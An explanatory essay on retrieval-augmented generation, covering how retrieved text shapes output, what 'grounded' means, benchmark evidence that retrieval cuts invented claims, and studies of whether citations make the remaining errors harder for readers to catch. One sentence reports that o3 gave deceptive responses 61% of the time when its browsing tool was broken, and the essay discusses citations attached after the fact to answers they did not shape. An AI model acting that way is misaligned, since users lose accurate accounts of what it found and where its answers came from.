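# Retrieval for facts and retrieval for ideas: what supplying sources to a language model constrains

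## How retrieved text enters a model's output, and the two jobs it is given

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model together with a request. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Without retrieval, it can draw only on the request and its parametric memory, meaning whatever it can produce from the numerical weights set by training. With retrieval, it can also draw on the retrieved context, the fetched text placed in its input before it writes. Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Chat were early public examples, returning a written answer with references where older search engines returned a list of links.

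Retrieval is usually added to reduce confabulation, which is fluent content, presented as fact, that neither the evidence nor the world supports. Most papers call it hallucination. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report on a September 2025 research seminar, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms and credit retrieval with combating the problem. One of the seminar's working groups also wanted these systems to serve tasks ranging from factual lookup to creative writing. The purpose of the retrieved text changes across that range, though the machinery can stay the same. Retrieval for facts is meant to produce output that contains only what the retrieved text supports, while retrieval for ideas is meant to produce output that departs from that text and is useful or interesting.

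### From request to output

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system shows its steps in a simple form.

1. Before any request arrives, the system prepares its collection. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turned every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related content near one another.
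2. When a request comes in, a second encoder turns it into a list of the same length. This list is the query.
3. The system ranks passages by similarity to the query. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products; a higher total means a closer match.
4. It keeps the few passages at the top of the ranking, five or ten of them during training in the 2020 system.
5. It joins the selected passages to the request. The combined text is the prompt.
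6. The model continues the prompt, token by token, and the continuation is the output.
7. Some systems add citations. The model may write them as it goes, or a separate search may attach them once the answer exists, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

Each step can be done in different ways. In the search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own queries to a web search engine and receives the results as further input. The fifteen models tested averaged between three and five searches per question. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) supplied only the titles and abstracts of eight research papers at a time, and some of its selection methods followed citation links as well as similarity.

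A passage can closely resemble a question and still be wrong, out of date, or about another person of the same name. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the system will return the nearest passages even when nothing in the collection answers the question. The similarity ranking doesn't establish whether the retrieved text contains enough information for an answer, a condition known as sufficient context.

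### What the retrieved text changes

Call the request x and the output y. Without retrieval, the model assigns each possible output a probability p(y | x), the probability of y given x, and it builds that number up one token at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Now write D for the retrieved context. With retrieval the expression becomes

p(y | x, D) = p(y₁ | x, D) × p(y₂ | x, D, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, D, y₁, y₂) × …

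The model's weights are the same in both lines. D is extra text in front of the continuation. This makes for an easy control experiment, and Wang and colleagues use it: leave D empty, keep everything else, and compare. (The 2020 system was slightly more elaborate. One version ran the model once per passage and averaged the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to passages that the retriever had ranked higher.)

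The second expression does not require y to follow from D. The last step of a language model converts scores into probabilities, and the standard conversion gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Adding D therefore changes how likely each sentence is but makes none impossible. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, but this step does not check whether D supports the result.

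In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", in line with its older training data. To see how this can happen, suppose that "Two" has a probability of 0.8 and "Three" 0.1 without the document, and that these become 0.5 and 0.4 with it. The document has quadrupled the probability of the right answer, but the wrong answer is still more likely.

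Their remedy was to exaggerate whatever difference the document makes. At each token they multiply the probability by a correction,

p(y | x, D) × [ p(y | x, D) / p(y | x) ]^α,

and rescale so that the results add up to one. A larger α means a stronger correction. With α = 1, "Two" in the made-up case comes to 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.8), about 0.31, and "Three" to 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1), or 1.6. If the remaining answers keep their combined 0.1, "Three" ends up with about 80% of the total.

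Shi and colleagues tried this on documents in which researchers had replaced the true answer with a random name, so a model could give the expected reply only by following the document. With ordinary decoding, the largest LLaMA model they tested did so for 9.6% of questions; the correction raised that to 37.7%. FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, reached 73.0% without the correction, though its training had included the dataset the questions came from. How far a model follows D seems to depend heavily on its training.

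More recent work supports this. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested base models, which have had no instruction training, and instruction-tuned models on easy questions with a random document in the prompt. The base models still answered 89.4% correctly, but the instruction-tuned models declined to answer 97.6% of the time, although they could answer from the question alone. *GRIP* (2026) describes the opposite tendency: with retrieval in place, models often behave as if they were computing something close to p(y | x), with little sensitivity to the evidence. Both findings may hold because a model can react strongly to a passage that is plainly off topic and weakly to the particular content of one that is on topic.

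Explicit instructions don't reliably keep a model to the supplied text either. In the grounding test from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the prompt includes an instruction to answer only from a supplied document, and the best of fifteen models from 2025 or earlier scored 74.2%. Some of the failures were answers too vague to be useful, and the automated judges matched human raters on only roughly 72% to 76% of a sample of 320 responses. Even so, a score in that range suggests that a document in the prompt does not strictly constrain the output.

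Parametric memory and retrieved text can also mix within a single phrase. When Lewis and colleagues asked their system for a quiz clue about Hemingway, the passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the start of the title. After the title's first token, the influence of individual passages levelled off. Given only the opening words, the model could complete the title without retrieval. So the passage prompted the choice of book, and the weights supplied the rest of its name. In one test set, the same system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is a benefit of parametric memory, but it also shows that an answer may not come from the retrieved text.

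*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) measures how far the retrieved text, D, moves the model. It takes the average log-probability per token of a target answer with D and subtracts the same figure without D. A separate check is needed to tell whether D supports what the model then writes.

### Four meanings of "grounded"

Grounding is the practice of supplying retrieved text so that the output will rest on it. Authors often use the word as though supplying the text settled the matter. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), for instance, describes the result of combining retrieved context with the request as responses that are "both grounded and explainable". At least four properties hide in the word, and a claim can have three of them and lack the fourth. Take an invented passage about a weighbridge, a large scale for loaded carts and lorries:

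> The public weighbridge at Corrie Street opened in 1911. Its first clerk, Ada Moss, worked there for 26 years. In 1958 the council closed it and sold the scale to a scrap dealer.

A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim on the strength of the passage. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives raters a test for this, in which they put "According to" and the source in front of the claim and ask whether the resulting sentence is true. The claim need not appear word for word in the passage. For example, one of the paper's passages says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968, which supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Suppose someone asks when the weighbridge opened, and the model writes that it opened in 1911,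 the year of George V's coronation. The coronation did take place in 1911, the date in the passage prompted the model to mention it, and the passage covers the question. But the passage doesn't support the claim about the coronation, because no reader could learn about the coronation from it.

Support is a relation between two texts, and a rater can judge it without access to the model. Causation is harder to judge because it depends on what the model would have written if D had been different or absent. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. A retrieved document names Berlin, but the model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cites the document because it fits. The claim is true, and the document covers the question and supports the answer, but it did not influence the answer. They call this post-rationalization, and they reserve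 "faithful" for citations whose source both supports the claim and influenced it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

An answer can also fail only on truth. If the weighbridge opened in 1912 but the passage says 1911, a model that copies "1911" has a supporting source, has used it, and has answered the whole question, but its answer is false. Lewis and colleagues warned at the outset that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factual accuracy from their test and leave the quality of the source to other measures. This separation is sensible, but it means that a high score for support is evidence of truth only if someone has also vetted the collection.

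The remaining property, coverage, depends on D and the request, not on any single claim. If a user asks when the weighbridge opened and how much the scrap dealer paid, the passage gives the year but not the price. An output that gives only the year is true, supported by the passage and drawn from it, but it leaves half the question unanswered, and a good answer would say so. An output can also fall short when D contains enough information. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model is given a detailed report on renewable energy and asked for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power. It replies that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges. They mark such replies as ineligible and count them as inaccurate, because a model could otherwise score highly while making almost no specific claims.

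Researchers who disagree about confabulation often disagree about which of these properties matters. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. The term "hallucination" was first used in machine translation for output unrelated to the source text, and later widened to cover any fluent falsehood. By the definition given above, content is confabulated only if it is both false and unsupported by the evidence. This excludes the coronation, which is true, and the copied misprint, which a source supports. Both are still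 failures of a kind, and a reported drop in "hallucinations" may refer to either of them or to confabulation.

Liu and colleagues add that every such judgment assumes a policy for conflicts, such as "the document overrides memory". Retrieval changes the model's input but doesn't supply this policy, which has to come from training, instructions or the decoding method.

### Two jobs with opposite tests

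In retrieval for facts, the output should add nothing that the sources do not support. Under the grounding test of Cheng and colleagues, a response fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt. The people who wrote the test's prompts were told to avoid requests for creative responses, for which this rule would make no sense.

In retrieval for ideas, an output that only restates the sources has failed. Retrieval was used for facts first. Lewis and colleagues designed their system for knowledge-intensive tasks, which a person could not reasonably do without looking something up. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) traces how the technique moved from question answering to generating research ideas. Systems that retrieve "inspirations" from earlier papers followed from 2023, including *SciMON* (Wang, Downey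 and colleagues, 2023), whose stated aim was ideas that do more than paraphrase their background material. As early as 1986, Don Swanson had argued that the existing literature could yield new hypotheses.

The 2026 ideation study by Wang and colleagues scores ideas for quality, novelty and diversity. One of its novelty measures compares each idea with the papers supplied to the model, so it rewards distance from D, which a factual test would penalize. Distance alone is not enough, since random words would also be far from any source. Shahhosseini and colleagues insist that an idea also needs value, meaning that it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. When three doctoral students checked 20 ideas, the automated judge's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68 for novelty relative to the supplied papers, but at only 0.31 for quality. The sample is small, but it seems much easier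 to detect ideas that fail by staying close to the sources than to identify good ones.

The weighbridge passage can be used for both jobs. Suppose one person asks when the weighbridge opened and who its first clerk was, and another asks for the beginning of a short story inspired by the passage. The outputs below are invented, like the passage.

| Output | Sentence | Error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
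| Answer | The weighbridge opened in 1911. | No | The passage gives the year. |
| Answer | Its first clerk was Ada Moss, who worked there for 26 years. | No | The passage gives the name and the length of service. |
| Answer | She retired in 1937. | Yes | The passage has no starting date for Moss and no retirement. |
| Answer | Local carters trusted her readings. | Yes | Nothing in the passage bears on this. |
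| Story | The weighbridge at Corrie Street opened in 1911, and its first clerk was Ada Moss. | Yes, if the rest is like it | It restates the passage. |
| Story | Every evening she copied the day's weights into a second ledger, and no two pages agreed. | No | It departs from the passage and gives the story a subject. |
| Story | In 1958 the scrap dealer lifted the scale and found all 26 years of it. | No | It puts details from the passage to a new use. |
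| Story | Author's note: council files confirm that Moss kept false books. | Yes | It presents an invention as fact. |

The weighbridge passage doesn't support the claim that Moss retired in 1937, because it doesn't give her start date, and she may have left for another job or died while still employed. A rater might hesitate, since 1911 plus 26 is 1937 and Harrison's age also had to be calculated, but Harrison's passage contains both dates needed for the calculation.

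The second ledger would be a confabulation in the answer, but in the story it is the kind of invention readers want, and it deceives nobody because nobody offers it as fact. The author's note makes a claim about the world, so it can't be invented like the rest of the story. Such notes are rare in fiction, but a research proposal nearly always contains their equivalent. The proposal's central idea should depart from the retrieved papers, while its account of what those papers found has to pass the test for facts.

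## The case that retrieval reduces invented claims

The case for retrieval is strongest for specific facts that somebody has already written down, such as the opening date of the weighbridge or the facts in a research proposal's account of earlier papers. Language models make many of their errors on such facts. A search can often find the correct information, and a reader can check the answer against the source it cites.

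### Where memory fails

Parametric memory works well for facts that many pages repeat. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without browsing, OpenAI's GPT-5 models get only about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact, a test whose topics the web covers extensively. Obscure facts are harder. The same researchers used identical templates to write short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about ones they had made up. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to answer about the obscure ones and get them wrong. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure one leaves a faint trace that gives a guess some chance of being right.

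Larger models only partly solve this. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of entities and their relations, separates failures to recognise the subject of a question from errors in particular facts about it. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights failed to recognise the subject 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. Errors in particular facts fell much less. This is plausibly because, as Fan and colleagues suggest, many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text.

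A model can't have learned about events that happened after its training data ends. For earlier events, recency seems to matter little. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), small models answered wrongly 79.6% of the time on prompts about 2020 and 82.3% on prompts about 2022.

Retrieval could also help when a model fails to recall a fact that was very probably in its training data. Cheng and colleagues tested models' memory using only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to train on. The questions include the boiling point of triphosgene and who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. They made the test hard by keeping only questions that five freely downloadable models had all got wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the fifteen models tested, answered 76.4% correctly from memory,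 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6%.

### What the model can see

Liu and colleagues explain why retrieval should reduce invented claims. They define hallucination relative to a reference world W, which determines what is true for the task, and a view V(W, x), which is the part of that world available to the model for request x. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in W, under the policy chosen for resolving conflicts between sources.

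Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse, who won. Without retrieval, the view is empty, but the answer is still false because W contains the prize records, even though the model had no access to them. Retrieval adds the announcement to the view without changing W.

This account also predicts how much retrieval should help in different cases. Liu and colleagues expect large gains when W lies outside the model and consists mostly of individual facts, and smaller gains when the answer has to be inferred. For example, if the question is whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, documents about birds and gravity would supply premises, but the model would still have to work out the answer. They also expect little benefit in running code or navigating a website, where the truth depends on the current state of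 a program or page. And a model with a perfect set of documents can still misread them. Theirs is a position paper, so these predictions need to be checked against experiments that others have run.

A developer can also reduce false answers by training a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. But the newer model did not give more correct answers, with 22% correct compared with 24% for o4-mini. Retrieval can also increase the number of correct answers, because it can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

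### Sources that a reader can open

A citation at least gives a doubtful reader somewhere to check a claim, which an answer from memory does not. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. That paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time, so anyone who opens it can find the mistake.

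Models can also write citations from memory, but many of these are faulty. Asai, a researcher quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its literature citations wrong. Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference without web search, compared with 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the figure fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. This may be the clearest way retrieval helps readers check claims, since they can do little with a reference to a paper that does not exist.

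Checking citations still takes time. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten responses, because they had to understand the cited papers first. Fan and colleagues therefore built an automated judge that fetches the sources and reads relevant parts of their full text. Its judgments matched the postgraduates' 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on whether the content had support. Specific citations therefore help both people and software find errors.

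### Comparisons on short questions

Early studies often measured how many errors remained after retrieval, but not how many occurred without it. In *DelucionQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote 913 questions about a Jeep manual and gave ChatGPT passages retrieved by four methods. Crowd workers checked each sentence of the answers against the passages. Depending on the retrieval method, between 23% and 46% of the answers counted as hallucinated, but the study had no condition without retrieval for comparison.

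SimpleQA, which has about four thousand questions according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, allows a more direct comparison. A system card is a developer's report on tests of a new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly without using the web. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% accuracy for the same model with web search, so it answered at most 4.9% wrongly. The two figures come from different reports, and the set-ups may have differed in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be faulty, which leaves little room for further improvement.

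Search helped much less on questions that need an intermediate step. Cheng and colleagues took simple questions and replaced the main name with a description, so that a question about John Lennon's birthplace might become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Their actual questions concerned much less famous people and things. Search raised the share that Gemini models of the time answered correctly only from 30% to 38%. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 83.8% on the full search test, about half of which consists of such two-step questions.

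The same benchmark scores memory and search separately for all fifteen models, with 2,104 questions on memory and 1,884 on search. Versions of Gemini judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on memory and 73.2% on search, and GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% and 67.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on both, at 63.2% and 63.9%. These differences don't measure the effect of search, because the two tests ask different questions and the designers removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

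The fifteen models' scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% when they answered from memory, but only from 60.0% to 83.8% when they used a search engine. Search can apparently bring models that recall little much closer to models that recall a lot.

Low accuracy also doesn't always mean many false answers. On the memory test, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and got about 16% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined only 14.0% and got about 55% wrong. On the search test, both models got about 10% wrong. The difference in false answers between the two tests was large for Claude and modest for GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini had the larger difference in accuracy.

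### Comparisons on longer answers

OpenAI also compared whole paragraphs written with browsing on and off. It used prompts from LongFact, which are requests for detail about broad concepts or particular objects such as people and places, and from FActScore, which are requests for biographies. OpenAI's model o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and further runs of o3 with web access checked them in batches of ten. OpenAI published the shares of incorrect claims in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

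| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off → on | o3, off → on | o4-mini, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.1% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing reduced errors most in biographies, by about three quarters for gpt-5-thinking and o3 and by 86% for o4-mini. A biography is full of dates, places and job titles, which a model can look up one by one. Broad concepts left less room for improvement, and o4-mini did slightly worse on them with browsing.

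The table also shows that gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors on all three tests than o3 with browsing. In this case, changes to the model mattered more than access to the web.

Fan and colleagues' main test is harder because it asks models to cite a source for every factual claim, including in answers to two follow-up questions. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. For each of the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 opening questions and sampled five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they used 200 opening questions, which produced 600 responses, and counted a whole response as wrong if it contained an invented package, import or function call. Versions of GPT-5-mini with web access served as judges.

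| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, off → on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate. The drop of about 30 points was larger than the roughly 20-point gap without search between Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the family, and Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose slightly with search in two cells of the table, but with samples of this size, both rises could be chance.

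These rates count a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. A model without search has to recall its sources as well as its facts, so the test probably overstates how much search reduces false claims. OpenAI's test of longer answers avoids this problem because it grades claims on whether they are true, not whether the cited page supports them. It has other weaknesses, such as using o3 to grade o3. Still, both tests showed large gains on detailed, factual material.

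On research questions with search on, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. The difference may be because GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a search result can give the model a paper's title without its findings.

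Results on everyday requests are similar, though the evidence is less complete. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including tax, law and current events, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), repeats rates that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation. These were 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when browsing is on. The website Aigazine reports that 5.8%, 8.8% and 7.3% of these models' responses, respectively, contained a major error. If, as seems likely, the two sets of figures describe the same measure without and with browsing, browsing reduced the share of responses with a major error by 31% to 57%, depending on the model.

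### Where the gains are largest

These results mostly fit the prediction that retrieval helps most with individual facts. Invented claims fell most on short factual questions and biographies, followed by cited claims about research papers and medical guidelines. Gains were small on two-step questions and broad concepts, and uneven on law.

This may be because the model still has to apply what a search finds. In one of the legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the user asks whether a witness may testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A search can find the rule of evidence, but the model has to work out how it applies to the mechanic's statement.

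In programming, GPT-5.2-thinking made about half as many errors with search, but Claude Opus 4.5 showed no improvement. These results only partly fit the theory of Liu and colleagues, which would predict a clear gain because a model can look up whether a package or function exists. Access to a fact may not help if the model doesn't search for it or doesn't detect that it needs to.

### What the error rates count

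According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, error rates are far lower per claim than per response because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both rates. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The responses were short, with an average of 7.7 correct claims each.

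The difference matters more as the text gets longer. If each of n claims has the same chance e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

In the biography results for gpt-5-thinking, e was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. At those rates, browsing would reduce the expected number of errors in a report with 100 claims from 3.7 to 1, and the chance of at least one error from about 98% to about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chances would differ, but a large reduction per claim can still leave most long reports with a mistake somewhere. Most of the tests above used short answers and do not show whether the rates per claim would hold in a long report.

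Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, with browsing, got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of responses. The December figures that Aigazine gives for GPT-5 Thinking are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. One rate fell by three quarters while the other rose, which suggests that the prompts, the grader or the model version had changed. Humans agreed with OpenAI's August grader on only 75% of claims, although when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it tended to side with the grader. A difference like 1.1% against 0.7% on broad concepts therefore means little by itself. The fall from 24.2% to 5.7% on biographies is much harder to attribute to grading mistakes.

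The choice of benchmark questions favours retrieval. Designers usually choose questions with a single, stable answer so that a judge can mark the responses. In the search test by Cheng and colleagues, three people used Google to confirm every answer, so the answers were on the web. Users also ask questions that no page answers, and searches sometimes fail. In one OpenAI test with a broken browsing tool, o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

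Tests that ask only single questions also can't detect errors that carry over into later responses in a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones.

Despite these limits, the evidence supports the claim that retrieval usually prevents a large share of the errors a model would make from memory, when the question depends on specific facts and the model can find and read a source that states them. Errors fell by about 30% to nearly 90% in the tests of short factual questions, biographies, research papers and medical guidelines.

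## The case that retrieval makes invented claims harder to notice

Critics of retrieval can accept that it prevents many errors and still argue that readers catch a smaller share of those that remain, because the remaining errors look more credible. A lower error count therefore does not settle how many errors mislead people. Someone who reads only that Ada Moss retired from the weighbridge in 1937 may wonder where the date came from. The same statement is easier to believe when it follows two correct details about her and appears beside a link to a page about the weighbridge.

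Retrieval could also make invented claims harder to notice by filtering out the errors that are easy to catch, even for readers who aren't swayed by citations. It mostly removes errors that some page plainly contradicts, many of which a reader with a search engine could have caught. The remaining errors include mistakes copied from a source, subtle misreadings and details that no page covers, all of which are harder to check.

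### Errors that pass the reader

The quantity that matters to a reader is

errors that pass = error rate × (1 − share of errors the reader catches).

The figures below are invented to show how the two parts interact.

| Case | Errors per 100 answers | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Retrieval, large fall in errors | 12 | 10% | about 11 |
| Retrieval, smaller fall in errors | 18 | 10% | about 16 |

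In both cases with retrieval, the model makes fewer errors, but readers are less likely to notice each one. Readers end up better off when the model makes 12 errors and slightly worse off when it makes 18. Retrieval can therefore reduce the number of invented claims while making the remaining ones harder to notice, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

If readers catch half of the errors without retrieval and a tenth with it, they miss fewer errors with retrieval only if the error rate falls to less than 0.5 / 0.9 of its old level, a drop of more than 44%. If they catch a quarter with retrieval, the rate has to drop by more than a third. The reductions in the previous section range from about 30% to nearly 90%, so some fall short of both thresholds and others exceed both.

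The critics need evidence that citations raise trust even when the cited sources support nothing in the answer, or that people accept more wrong answers when they see citations. Showing only that citations raise trust is not enough, because more trust is reasonable if cited answers are more often right.

### Trust in answers with citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. They took answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above some search results. One group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same text with clickable links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, which is unlikely to be chance but is small.

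In some answers to seven of the questions, the researchers also replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.021, which they could not distinguish from no change. They conclude that references raise trust even when they are invalid. Their data support a narrower claim, because they replaced only one link per answer and the margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.05, roughly half the trust the links had added.

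In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people type in ten questions of their own and rate their trust in ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 10. The replies had zero, one or five citations. Some people got links that a search engine had found for the reply, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

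After Ding and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than none. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so this is weak evidence that random citations raise trust at all, although the paper's abstract states it as a finding. Participants did respond, at least a little, to whether the citations were relevant.

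Preference data suggest that readers are less discerning. *Search Arena* (2025) collected people's preferences between answers from models with web search. People favoured answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29), and favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have differed in other ways.

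On questions about scientific literature, people seem more discriminating about citations. Users of *SciArena* (2025) preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer citations in total and penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch without opening the sources, but it is much harder to notice that a real, relevant paper does not support the claim attached to it.

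The largest recent experiment found hardly any effect of sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots had source icons, some had a statement of the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither. Participants rated answers with source icons the most accurate on average, at 3.79 out of 5, but no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

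Participants in that experiment could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63, even though the errors included advice to water a snake plant every day. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a rating of a correct answer would be higher than a rating of a wrong one only about 55% of the time. When people catch so few errors to begin with, a citation can't make them much worse at it.

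### How often people open the sources

Most people don't open the sources that an AI answer cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of users' browsing and found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. The count covered only the first three sources in each overview, and many searches are about things nobody would bother to check.

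People check somewhat more in experiments. Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues inspected the citations of about 10% of answers (193 of 1,976). They did this by moving the mouse over a citation's number to display the web address, so they may not have read any of the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references most often, at a rate of about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5 anyway, though 12 students are too few to generalize from.

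People describe themselves as more diligent. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online, which would not show up in a count of clicks on cited sources. Checking is also patchy among professionals. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of 30 peer reviewers in which 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

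Ding and colleagues found that people who check citations tend to trust the answers less. They interpret this as sceptical people choosing to check, which is plausible. Checking could also lower trust, but participants who inspected a random citation showed no clear loss of trust in the answers that followed.

### Whether readers catch wrong answers

Trust ratings show only indirectly what share of errors readers catch. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured that share. The study gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, selected because most people get them wrong. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table gives the percentage of Theta's wrong answers that participants rejected.

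| Theta's wrong answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| With an explanation | 17.2% | 23.1% |

In this experiment, sources helped people catch errors, the opposite of what the critics predict, while explanations made people catch fewer. People caught about as many errors when an answer had both as when it had neither, and systems that retrieve text usually supply both.

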